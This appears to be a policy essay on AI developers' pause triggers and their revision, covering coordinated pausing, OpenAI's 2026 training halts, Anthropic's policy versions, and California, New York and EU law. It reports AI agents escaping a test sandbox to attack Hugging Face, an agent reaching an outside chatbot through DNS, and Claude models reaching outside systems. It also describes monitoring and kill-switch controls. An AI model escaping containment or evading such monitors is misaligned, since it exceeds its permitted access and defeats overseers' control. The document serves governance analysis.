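During the pause, the developer would stop training and releasing the model that failed and any similar ones, restrict access to similar models already in use, and stop publishing related research. It could restrict access only if it had not published those models' weights. Alaga and Schuett were less certain that developers should also stop doing the research.

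The proposal does not define "similar" or say how badly a model has to fail. Those omissions are understandable in an early proposal, but they leave out the hardest part. In a survey of 51 experts cited in the proposal, 93% agreed that companies should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities, but this was easy to agree with because each expert could decide what counted as sufficient.

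The scheme has four versions, which differ in what makes a company stop.

| Version | What makes a developer pause | Likely trouble with antitrust law |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Little, if each company decides alone |
| Agreement | A promise to the other developers | Most |
| Shared auditor | A contract with an auditor that tests several companies' models | Some, since competitors still accept common terms |
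| Legal duty | The government | Least |

Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition, and a pact to delay new products restricts what customers can buy. Good intentions may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a professional body's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. An AI pause has a stronger safety case than that ban did, but company lawyers would still worry about antitrust liability.

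Alaga and Schuett suggest that a third party could ease some of these concerns by reporting that a model has failed. An auditor could do this under separate contracts with each company, so that competitors would not have to discuss their plans. A law would be cleaner, and only a law could bind an unwilling company.

### OpenAI's summer halts

OpenAI first seriously tested the idea of a safety pause in 2026. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the system it had built by then. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese account of the document, OpenAI now takes each model through three stages, which are research, use by its own staff and public release. A model must pass a safety review before entering the next stage, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

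The company arrived at this system after three overlapping halts.

| When | What OpenAI had observed | What stopped | What allowed work to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks, apparently from late July | Agents had escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| From 7 August | Astra might be capable of advanced cyberattacks on its own | Work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | Each job moving to a more secure environment |
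| 20 September to 1 October | An agent in training had reached an outside chatbot | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | New blocks in two independent layers |

The Hugging Face attack was a failure of containment. During an internal test of hacking ability, agents turned a service for storing software packages into a message board and reached the internet through it. According to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026), thousands of agents found a way out and hundreds joined the attack. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems if they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks.

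On the night of 6 August, OpenAI separately concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, meaning roughly that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The next day, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

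The prewritten rule does not appear to have caused OpenAI's two-week training pause. Kahn dates the start of the pause to late July, before OpenAI had reached its conclusion about Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also places the pause after the Hugging Face incident and says its purpose was to secure the training systems. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, notes that the Preparedness Framework had committed the company to pausing development at the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown on Astra as something the framework required.

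The training pause looks like a new judgment about an incident, while the restrictions on Astra came from the prewritten rule. OpenAI made this difference somewhat unclear. When it announced the pause on 18 August, it cited both developments but told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

The rule deserves credit for making OpenAI act without proof that Astra was Critical. But OpenAI did less than "halt further development" might suggest, since training and testing that met the new requirements could continue. OpenAI could defend this by pointing to the word "specified", because it had announced the stricter controls along with the finding.

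The official order of events is also odd, because OpenAI never publicly declared Astra Critical without declaring it safe enough to release at the same time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. On 1 September, it announced in a single post that Astra met the Critical threshold and that the safeguards were good enough for release.

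OpenAI did publish some of its evidence. It took the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the Hugging Face attack and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, its earlier model, went after those targets in 56% of trials when OpenAI turned off its normal safeguards, while Astra never did. This is good evidence that Astra behaved better in that setting, though a capable model may recognise a test based on a famous incident.

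OpenAI wrote that the halts caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. These burdens make it harder to dismiss the pause as publicity, and they also give the company a reason to want its competitors under the same rules.

### The September halt

One of the changes OpenAI announced in August was a small trigger that is better designed than most large ones. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule has a clear indicator and a deadline, defaults to stopping, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue.

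The rule soon faced a test on 20 September, when an agent training on a search task found that it could send questions to a public chatbot through DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI stopped the job two and a half hours after that. If the alert was of the most serious kind, staff took about two hours longer than the rule allowed.

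The 30-minute rule covered the job in question, but OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness there, wrote that "all inference" for those models remained stopped. No published rule seems to have required a halt that broad, so this too was largely a fresh judgment. The public could still use ChatGPT as normal. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that OpenAI also decided to begin a new run with more alignment training instead of restarting the one that had produced the escape, even though that run's reward system already penalised such behaviour.

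The company also set stricter conditions for resuming than it had in August. In August it had restarted its largest run once new requirements were in place, and an agent reached the internet 23 days later. This time it promised to confirm that it had closed the gap and to attack its own system to look for others. The pause ended on 1 October. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the company's announcement on 23 October that training had resumed, with internet access barred.

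OpenAI still chose the conditions and decided when it had met them. Outsiders also could not be sure how large the problem was. Kahn reports that Transluce, a research group, found signs that an OpenAI agent tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not responded when Kahn wrote.

OpenAI later built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works even if researchers have not built a way to stop into their own programs, which should make the next halt quicker. The 35 seconds do not include the time people spend deciding whether to give the order.

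OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. This would change the default more thoroughly, because training could not continue without a written argument that it was safe enough, and nobody would have to prove that it should stop. OpenAI calls a full safety case an aspiration and admits that it cannot yet make one as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

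OpenAI's halts were also an informal test of the voluntary version of coordinated pausing. OpenAI had stopped some of its work and publicly explained why, so its competitors knew of the danger, but not all of them stopped. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause. But after reviewing more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic disclosed three escapes in which Claude models had reached outside systems. According to 北京商报, the company then moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, froze the configuration of some training environments and paused non-essential training.

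Two leading companies stopped some work, but they acted separately, each for its own reasons and on its own terms. OpenAI's Pachocki told reporters in August that developers needed tools for coordinating the pace of work across companies and countries. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Sam Altman later discussed a joint voluntary pause with staff, though agreement with competitors might be difficult.

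### What the law can enforce

So far, whether a fired trigger leads to action depends almost entirely on the company keeping its own promise. California's SB 53 penalizes large developers that break their published frameworks, which must also cover models they use internally, but the company still writes the thresholds and chooses the actions. The state can act against a company that carries on past a point where it promised to halt, but has little to enforce if the company wrote only that it "may consider" a pause.

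SB 53 sets triggers for reporting, but the reporting duties don't require a developer to stop anything. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or inform an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and Stelling and colleagues note that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing power to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The fine would matter little to a company willing to spend that much on an investigation. Publicity or a lawsuit from investors would probably worry it more.

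New York came closer to setting a trigger. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The amended law takes effect in January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The ban would have been hard to apply, because a court would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable, but it would not have depended on the company's own promises.

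The European Union's Code of Practice requires stronger action than either state law when a trigger fires. Companies that sign it agree to go ahead with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, and to restrict, withdraw or withhold it if they don't. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. Signing is voluntary, though companies use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory. Fines under the Act can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is €600 million, which could be comparable to the cost of delaying a model.

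Laws that hold companies to their own documents can also affect what companies put in those documents. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), designed to meet the Californian and European requirements, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its own practice. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and can go beyond what the law requires. There are good reasons to separate legal duties from evolving research practice, but a regulator might then find it harder to enforce a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, such as the promise to halt at Critical.

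The White House Accord of September 2026 is a weaker restraint because its commitments are voluntary, but it may be more useful for gathering evidence because it encourages companies to admit embedded evaluators. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later. Those standards might eventually include triggers, but the Accord appears to set none.

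| Instrument | Does it fix a trigger for stopping? | Who sets the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No, it requires companies to publish and follow their own | The company |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, after the amendments | The company |
| EU Code of Practice | It fixes the action but not the threshold | The company |
| White House Accord | Apparently not | Nobody yet |
| Amodei's proposed wait | Yes | The rule itself |

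### Amodei's proposed wait

The last row of the table refers to a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for an American law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of the most advanced AI. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which then build better ones still. The proposed wait would stop a company, for 60 to 90 days, from using a new model to help build the next one.

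This trigger is unusual because its only indicator is that a new model exists. Nobody has to show that the model is dangerous or estimate how much it speeds up research. The wait also slows fast developers more than slow ones.

Suppose staff using the newest model need four months to build its successor, and work half as fast with the previous model. Under a 90-day wait, they would do a month and a half's worth of work in the first three months and then need another two and a half months, so the successor would take five and a half months instead of four. Now suppose the newest model is good enough to cut the job to one month. Staff using the old model would finish in two months, before the wait was over, so the job would take twice as long. However fast the models became, only about four to six of them a year could help build their own successors.

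One objection to a 90-day wait is that it would be the same length for harmless and dangerous models. A dangerous model could be put to use on day 91 unless a separate rule required it to pass a test first. The wait would mainly give people time to run such tests. Active Site's laboratory trial took far longer than 90 days, so the wait would be too short to test for some dangers.

Someone would also have to define what counts as a new model. Developers often keep training the same model and produce many intermediate versions. If each version restarted the waiting period, staff might never be able to use their latest system. If only a new product name restarted it, the rule would restrain developers very little.

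Competition with other countries is a particular problem for Amodei's argument. He considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. If the United States alone waited, it would also lose some of its lead over those states, though much less than in a pause. He would limit the loss by keeping American controls on exports to China while seeking a safety agreement with the Chinese government. People who want a full stop will object that he accepts the race and only slows it. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This is also an if-then commitment, but people outside the company would have difficulty checking what it believes.

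OpenAI also wants international standards for deciding when development should slow or stop. Someone will have to check whatever thresholds governments choose. The wait between finishing a model and first using it for research would be easier to check than Anthropic's doubling or OpenAI's Critical level, because an evaluator inside the company could look up both dates. METR needed eleven weeks to estimate whether progress had doubled, and its answer was still open to dispute.

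## How companies have rewritten their triggers

California can hold a developer to its published safety framework, but the developer can publish a different one. Anthropic has put nine versions of its policy into effect since September 2023. OpenAI has published two versions of its Preparedness Framework and announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the second. Google DeepMind has revised its framework at least twice.

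Some of these changes were improvements, since the first versions were attempts at something nobody had done before. Three questions help to tell an improvement from an excuse:

- Did the company change the rule before or after it had evidence of how the rule would apply to a real model?
- Did the change loosen the rule or tighten it? A company loosens a rule when it makes the trigger harder to set off or the required action less demanding.
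- Would people who accepted the old rule have accepted the reason for changing it before they saw the evidence?

A company that tightens a rule after a bad surprise is learning from it, and one that loosens a rule after new evidence may be correcting a mistake. A revision is worrying when it loosens a rule that is about to apply, for a reason nobody would have accepted earlier. Outsiders have most trouble judging the timing, because a company sees its own test results first. A change that seems to come well before the rule would apply may have been made after the company saw results that would soon trigger it.

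### Anthropic's nine versions

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the company's changes in each version. The last column of the table is a judgment about the effect of each change, and Anthropic would describe some of the changes differently.

| Version | Date | Main changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First safety levels, with a numerical threshold for self-replication | |
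| 2.0 | October 2024 | Self-replication threshold becomes a "checkpoint"; longer gap between tests; new threshold for AI research | Mostly looser |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for helping states build weapons; no duty to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Mixed |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Security standard covers fewer kinds of insider | Looser |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No commitment to pause; new public reports and goals | Looser, with more disclosure |
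| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer definition of doubled progress | Looser on one reading |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The company's trust may demand an outside review | Tighter |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel weapons | Unclear |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Steady progress no longer counts as acceleration; fewer staff must see full reports; Anthropic must disclose when it redacts | Mixed |

Version 2.0 removed the clearest number in the first policy, a 50% success rate on self-replication tasks, which would have required level 3 safeguards. Under the new version, reaching the checkpoint only prompted more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic said it had chosen the original threshold partly to have something in place while it identified the threats, and that it no longer thought those abilities required such strong protection. People in 2023 would probably have accepted that reason, because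 the company had been open about how provisional its first policy was, but the change still left outsiders with less to check.

Anthropic also stopped specifying its tests in advance. Staff instead had to use the best available evidence to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic said that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand, and that fixed tests could miss new dangers. The change puts a heavier burden of proof on the company, but it also lets staff choose the tests after seeing how the model behaves, which pre-registration is supposed to prevent.

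The change to the testing schedule is harder to defend. In a review of its first year, Anthropic found that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It responded by extending the interval to six months, because the shorter one had made teams hurry. A three-day delay does not clearly justify three more months, even though anyone could have accepted in advance that rushing makes tests worse.

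A longer gap between tests also calls for a wider safety margin. At METR's first estimate of the long-run doubling time, seven months, three extra months require a margin about a third wider. Anthropic instead dropped its fixed buffer, which had required tests to give warning before a sixfold increase in effective computing power could bring a model to the dangerous level. The company admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer. It also said that the science was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be, though such uncertainty is usually a reason for a larger one.

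### Two changes before Claude Opus 4

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define level 4 before it trained a level 3 model. According to its March 2025 changelog, the company decided not to keep a commitment of this kind because dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups. Less than eight weeks later, it launched Claude Opus 4 under its level 3 protections. Obsolete reported in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company had released the model without meeting the earlier promise. Obsolete later clarified that Anthropic had discussed the change in a marked-up document linked from its version history page, although the page itself did not highlight the change.

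Anthropic's reason was a fair point about design, and the same revision added higher thresholds for biology and AI research. But the company already expected its next frontier model to come close to level 3, so the old promise would soon have required it to act. The promise would also have made the company explain how it would test for the next danger before it had a model that might pose it, and the new thresholds served that purpose only partly.

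Anthropic made the other change on 14 May, eight days before Opus 4 came out, when it narrowed the security standard that the model would have to meet. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable foreign government, from the threats it covered. Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic could meet the standard without being able to stop a skilled employee from stealing the model.

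The changelog gives a reasonable argument for this. Level 3 protections were mainly meant to stop large numbers of people from using an unguarded model to make weapons. Anthropic thought that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to lead to such misuse, and that few employees could carry out a theft. The corresponding danger from automated AI research was sabotage by the model itself, which could happen without a theft.

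People might well have accepted that argument in 2023, but it does not explain why the company made the change in the week before the standard took effect. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky later described confusion inside the company about what the standard required. Some staff thought it required that even sophisticated technical employees with authorised access to the model be unable to steal it. He thinks this would have been unrealistic in the time they had. Anthropic did not give lack of time as its reason. If that was the reason, the revision fails the third test badly, because the rule existed to stop the company from launching a model before the protections were ready.

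### A moving threshold for AI research

Anthropic has rewritten its trigger for automated AI research more often than any other. Version 2.0 introduced it, and version 2.1 split it into two thresholds. A model would cross the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. Once a model crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case", an argument that identified the main risks from a model with goals of its own and explained how the company had reduced them.

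On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold. It added that it was getting harder to rule out a crossing with confidence and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the lower threshold and, with it, the duty to write an affirmative case.

By the first two tests, this is one of the worst revisions in the policy's history, because Anthropic loosened the rule just when its staff could barely say that a model was below the threshold. The practical loss was smaller than this suggests. Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not it crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6. The new Risk Reports cover much of the same material, though a company can change what goes into a report more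 easily than it can explain away crossing a threshold.

The remaining threshold was a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate of progress or only doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic chose the first reading, which is much harder to satisfy. In July, it excluded cases in which AI tools keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. Both changes made the trigger harder to set off. Anthropic regarded them as expressing what it had meant all along, and the July change followed from its aim of detecting runaway acceleration.

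Neither kept Anthropic from meeting the threshold, which it announced it had done in November. By then, it mattered more that version 3.0 had changed the consequences of meeting it. Karnofsky wrote that the old policy would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down on its own if it had declared a model over the old acceleration threshold. The version in force in November called for ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development, tests of the models' behaviour and Risk Reports with outside review.

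The February revision may have spared Anthropic a halt eight and a half months later, but this is uncertain for three reasons. The old threshold depended on what a model could do, while the November decision rested on what the company expected from future models. The old policy also had an escape clause for dangerous competitors. Finally, Anthropic might have been slower to announce that it had crossed a threshold if the announcement had obliged it to stop.

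### What replaced the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped that language. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take regardless of its competitors from those it recommends for the whole industry. It will keep its level 3 protections, but stronger measures, such as security that can resist state-backed thieves, are now among the recommendations.

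Anthropic uses the recommendations to plan its work and to lobby governments, but it says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

GovAI noticed that the rewrite also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the listed dangers, along with references to cyber operations, and that the policy did not explain why. These unexplained changes therefore fail the third test. Cyber operations had never been a formal trigger, only a capability under active assessment. But within six months of the rewrite, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability.

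Anthropic replaced the old commitments with two kinds of document, the Risk Report and the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Risk Reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and outsiders must review the reports only in limited circumstances. The Roadmap lists public goals with target dates. Anthropic calls these goals "ambitious, yet achievable" and says they are not hard commitments.

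One of those roadmap goals, which Anthropic set in February, was to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks by 1 January 2027. The method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. By its own assessment in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September. Finishing nearly three months early may mean that a realistic goal motivated people, or that the goal was too easy.

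The new policy keeps some promises to delay, but they depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that nobody else is close, it will delay. That delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its protections are at least as good as theirs.

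These promises reverse the default for cases where Anthropic doesn't know how careful its competitors are being. The 2024 policy required the stronger safeguards unless Anthropic could point to a competitor without them. Version 3.0 requires a delay only if Anthropic has good evidence about its competitors, and the company concedes that it will often lack the necessary information.

### The dispute over version 3.0

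Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had been pressing for it for about a year, thinks the old commitments were badly designed and does not regret replacing them. Anthropic had derived them by asking in the abstract which safeguards would make the risk low, without asking whether it could build those safeguards in time.

For the filters on biological weapons, the answer turned out to be yes. At the next level, however, the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would cross the higher thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to protect the weights from the best state-backed thieves by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting it so heavily that the effect would be similar. He says that the urgency behind the level 3 work disappeared. Staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make ordinary improvements and hope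 that the deadline never came. He compares this with a runner who gets a better time by aiming for a personal record than for a world record.

He also says that everyone involved in deciding whether a model had crossed a line knew that a positive finding could do the company enormous damage, with little benefit to the public. He felt great pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

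This is a serious objection to strong triggers in general, because the more a trigger demands, the more reason whoever decides whether it has fired has to say that it hasn't. Anthropic could have kept the demand and given the decision to someone who would not be hurt by meeting it. Instead, in Version 3.0 it mostly removed the demand and left the decision with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

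Karnofsky's other main claim is that a substantial voluntary pause was "not a core goal" of the idea he helped METR develop in 2023, and that getting careful companies to slow down alone was never part of it. METR's original post had an exception for that situation. Karnofsky accepts that many people came to believe Anthropic had made commitments it could not later change, and he holds Anthropic responsible for that impression.

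Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was one of those people. He replied that Anthropic employees had told him so more than a dozen times. He had been asking them about what he saw as an earlier understanding that the company would not push the frontier of AI forward. By his account, they answered that this understanding had been vague, and that the scaling policy was the explicit commitment he should hold them to.

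Habryka argues that a company has not committed to pausing under some condition if it can rewrite the condition whenever it likes. In his view, the condition that mattered was whether Anthropic's leaders would think a pause was a good idea when the time came, and the policy did not mention it. The company could have written plainly that it would pause only when its competitors did, if that was what it meant. If it meant only to describe its current intentions, it should have told people that the document was not a promise.

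Hubinger, whose 2023 essay had called such policies "pauses done right", answered that the policy had been clear about when Anthropic would pause. He said that whether the company might later change those conditions was a separate matter. He had always expected the policies to work by turning into regulation, he said, and because he now thought this was extremely unlikely, he agreed that people should expect less from them.

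People also disagreed about what harm the promise had done. Habryka thought that people worried about AI had put most of their money and talent into evaluations and conditional commitments rather than campaigning to slow AI down directly. Another commenter said that people had relied on the promised pause when making career decisions. Karnofsky was surprised at how few specific examples anyone gave. He also thought that the weak political support for slowing AI was an even stronger argument against campaigning for an immediate pause.

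Habryka and Karnofsky are both partly right, because they are talking about promises of different sizes. Suppose that keeping a promise would cost a company *K*, and that breaking or rewriting it would cost *A* in trust, recruitment and embarrassment. The company will tend to keep the promise as long as

*K* < *A*

For the filters, *K* was moderate, and Anthropic did the work even though it could have amended the policy instead. Karnofsky says he had always relied on fear of embarrassment. For a pause of several years, *K* might be most of the company's value. No plausible amount of embarrassment outweighs that, so the promise to pause was worth very little as a guarantee, as Habryka says. Karnofsky wrote in February that he did not expect a policy like this to make any frontier company unilaterally pause or slow down significantly.

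OpenAI has since provided a small test of that prediction. In August it restricted work on Astra because of its own framework, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company's pause in training that summer was its first in response to safety concerns. The restrictions were partial and lasted a few weeks, much shorter than the years Karnofsky had in mind, so he could fairly say he was right. But they suggest that a prewritten rule can produce a short halt, which is more than people in the February debate assumed.

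### Applying the tests to version 3.0

Anthropic could argue that it passed the first test. No model had crossed a threshold that required a pause, and the company wrote that the situation it feared, in which it stopped while others continued, had "not yet arisen". Karnofsky adds that waiting until the last moment would have been worse, because it would have taught other companies that they could drop a promise as soon as it became inconvenient. This is a good argument for revising early, but the company already expected to reach the higher thresholds soon and knew that its safeguards would not be ready, so it could foresee how the original policy would affect it.

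The direction is easier to judge. The revision loosened what Anthropic had to do and tightened what it had to disclose.

Anthropic and Karnofsky stress different reasons, and one meets the third test better than the other. Anthropic mainly argues that if a careful company stops alone, careless ones may take the lead. People had accepted that reason from the beginning, at least as grounds for an exception. But the old exception would have required the company to identify a real competitor and publicly acknowledge the danger before lowering its safeguards. Under the new policy, the same reasoning applies before either has happened.

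Karnofsky's complaint about distorted judgments comes from experience, and it could have persuaded people in 2023. His point that the required security was out of reach could not have persuaded them, at least by itself, because the original policy was supposed to make the company wait in that case.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI first viewed version 3.0 negatively but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three choices if it could not build the safeguards in time. It could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and then use the escape clause, or openly drop the promise and offer something else. Using the escape clause would tempt it to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small. They preferred the third choice because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company would not follow.

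They also warned that other companies, which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, might now weaken them without adding any disclosure in return. They argued that a Risk Report that called the danger unacceptable while defending a launch would attract much less attention than a pause. In their view, Anthropic could also have made more promises that did not depend on its competitors, such as a minimum budget for the roadmap or board approval for the most capable models. They noted that it is unclear whether the company would pause even if it failed to meet the modest commitments it still makes unconditionally.

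Williams and Freund were less troubled than others by the loss of the pause commitment, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. Their verdict is therefore less of a defence of the old policy's design than it might seem. If informed readers never believed the central promise, dropping it did little harm, but other people had believed it and given the company credit for it for more than two years.

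### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that could block a release. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune that the company might now leave persuasion to society and regulators, or address it through its usage rules.

OpenAI already had some evidence when it made this change. In 2024 it had rated GPT-4o higher for persuasion than for any other danger it tracked, though only borderline "medium", well below the level that would have stopped a launch. The change loosened the framework, but the reason for it is respectable, and people could have accepted it in 2023. It is hard to distinguish dangerous persuasion from good advertising, and Karnofsky doubted that any fixed restriction suited persuasion.

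The same revision added the escape clause about rivals' releases. OpenAI wrote the clause before it first treated a model as High for biological weapons that July, and appears never to have used it. Competition was a foreseeable reason for an exception, and OpenAI attached conditions to the clause. The loosening therefore does fairly well on timing and reason, even if it weakens the promise when competition is fiercest.

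Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, was more concerned that the framework no longer required safety tests of models OpenAI had adapted with further training, a change the company had left out of its list. "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," he wrote, according to Fortune, though he was happy overall that the company had updated the document. Like Anthropic's version history, OpenAI's summary could mislead anyone who did not compare the old and new versions.

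OpenAI announced the next rewrite of its framework on 18 August 2026, eleven days after its warning about Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the reason was that models were "approaching or reaching the critical thresholds imagined in that document". By itself this is a poor reason, because OpenAI had written those thresholds for models that might reach them, and the arrival of such a model was a reason to apply the rule.

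The Hugging Face attack offered a better reason for the change, because it took place before release, when much of the framework's protection did not yet apply. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been running its new monitoring on the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI then made that monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. People in 2023 would surely have agreed that a safety rule should cover training if training proved dangerous.

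So far, OpenAI has made its practice stricter. It also judged Astra under the existing text on 1 September rather than revising the text first, which was the right order. As of early December, the company appears not to have published the new framework. The framework's treatment of the Critical level will matter most, since OpenAI now knows how burdensome that level can be.

### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

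Google DeepMind has tightened its framework more visibly than the other two companies have. In February 2025 it added recommended security levels for each dangerous capability and a first approach to handling models that might deceive the people overseeing them. In September 2025 it added a threshold for harmful manipulation, covering models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. It also extended its safety reviews to some large-scale uses of models inside the company, where a model that automates AI research could do damage without being released.

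The company added a threshold for manipulation five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. Both had access to much the same public research, so although either decision might be right, it is hard to argue that the evidence required it.

These additions do well on the third test, since few people would have objected in advance to covering more dangers. They also required little of Google DeepMind at the time, because it did not announce that any model had reached the new thresholds. But the February 2025 version also loosened the policy. The company presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers did the same. Anthropic reached a similar position a year later. Google DeepMind's change caused far less argument, probably because fewer people had believed that it was making a binding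 promise.

### Rules for changing the rules

To amend Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company publishes the new version no later than the day it takes effect. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a significant change and a justification for it within 30 days of making the change. Neither Anthropic's procedure nor the law gives outsiders a chance to object before a change takes effect.

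A notice period would make it harder for companies to loosen a standard just before a launch. With 90 days' notice, Anthropic's narrower security standard of 14 May 2025 would have taken effect on 12 August, long after the launch of Opus 4. The company would have had to meet the older standard, delay the model, or admit that it was breaking its policy. The March change would also have taken effect too late for that launch.

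A notice period is less effective against a company that plans ahead. Anthropic could have announced version 3.0 in November 2025 and still dropped its commitment to pause on the same day in February. The notice period therefore has to be longer than the time between the first sign that a model may cross a threshold and the model's launch. It should apply only to changes that loosen the rules, since nobody benefits from waiting three months for a stronger safeguard.

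Requiring outside consent addresses why a company changes a trigger as well as when. The simplest version would let Anthropic's trust veto any loosening. At present the board only has to consult the trust, though the trust already approves the choice of outside reviewers. A veto might not have changed the result in February 2026, because the trustees might have agreed with Karnofsky, as Williams and Freund partly did. But the company would have had to persuade someone who did not stand to gain from the change. Whoever holds the veto also needs to see unpublished test results to tell whether the company is changing a rule because it has just failed to meet that rule.

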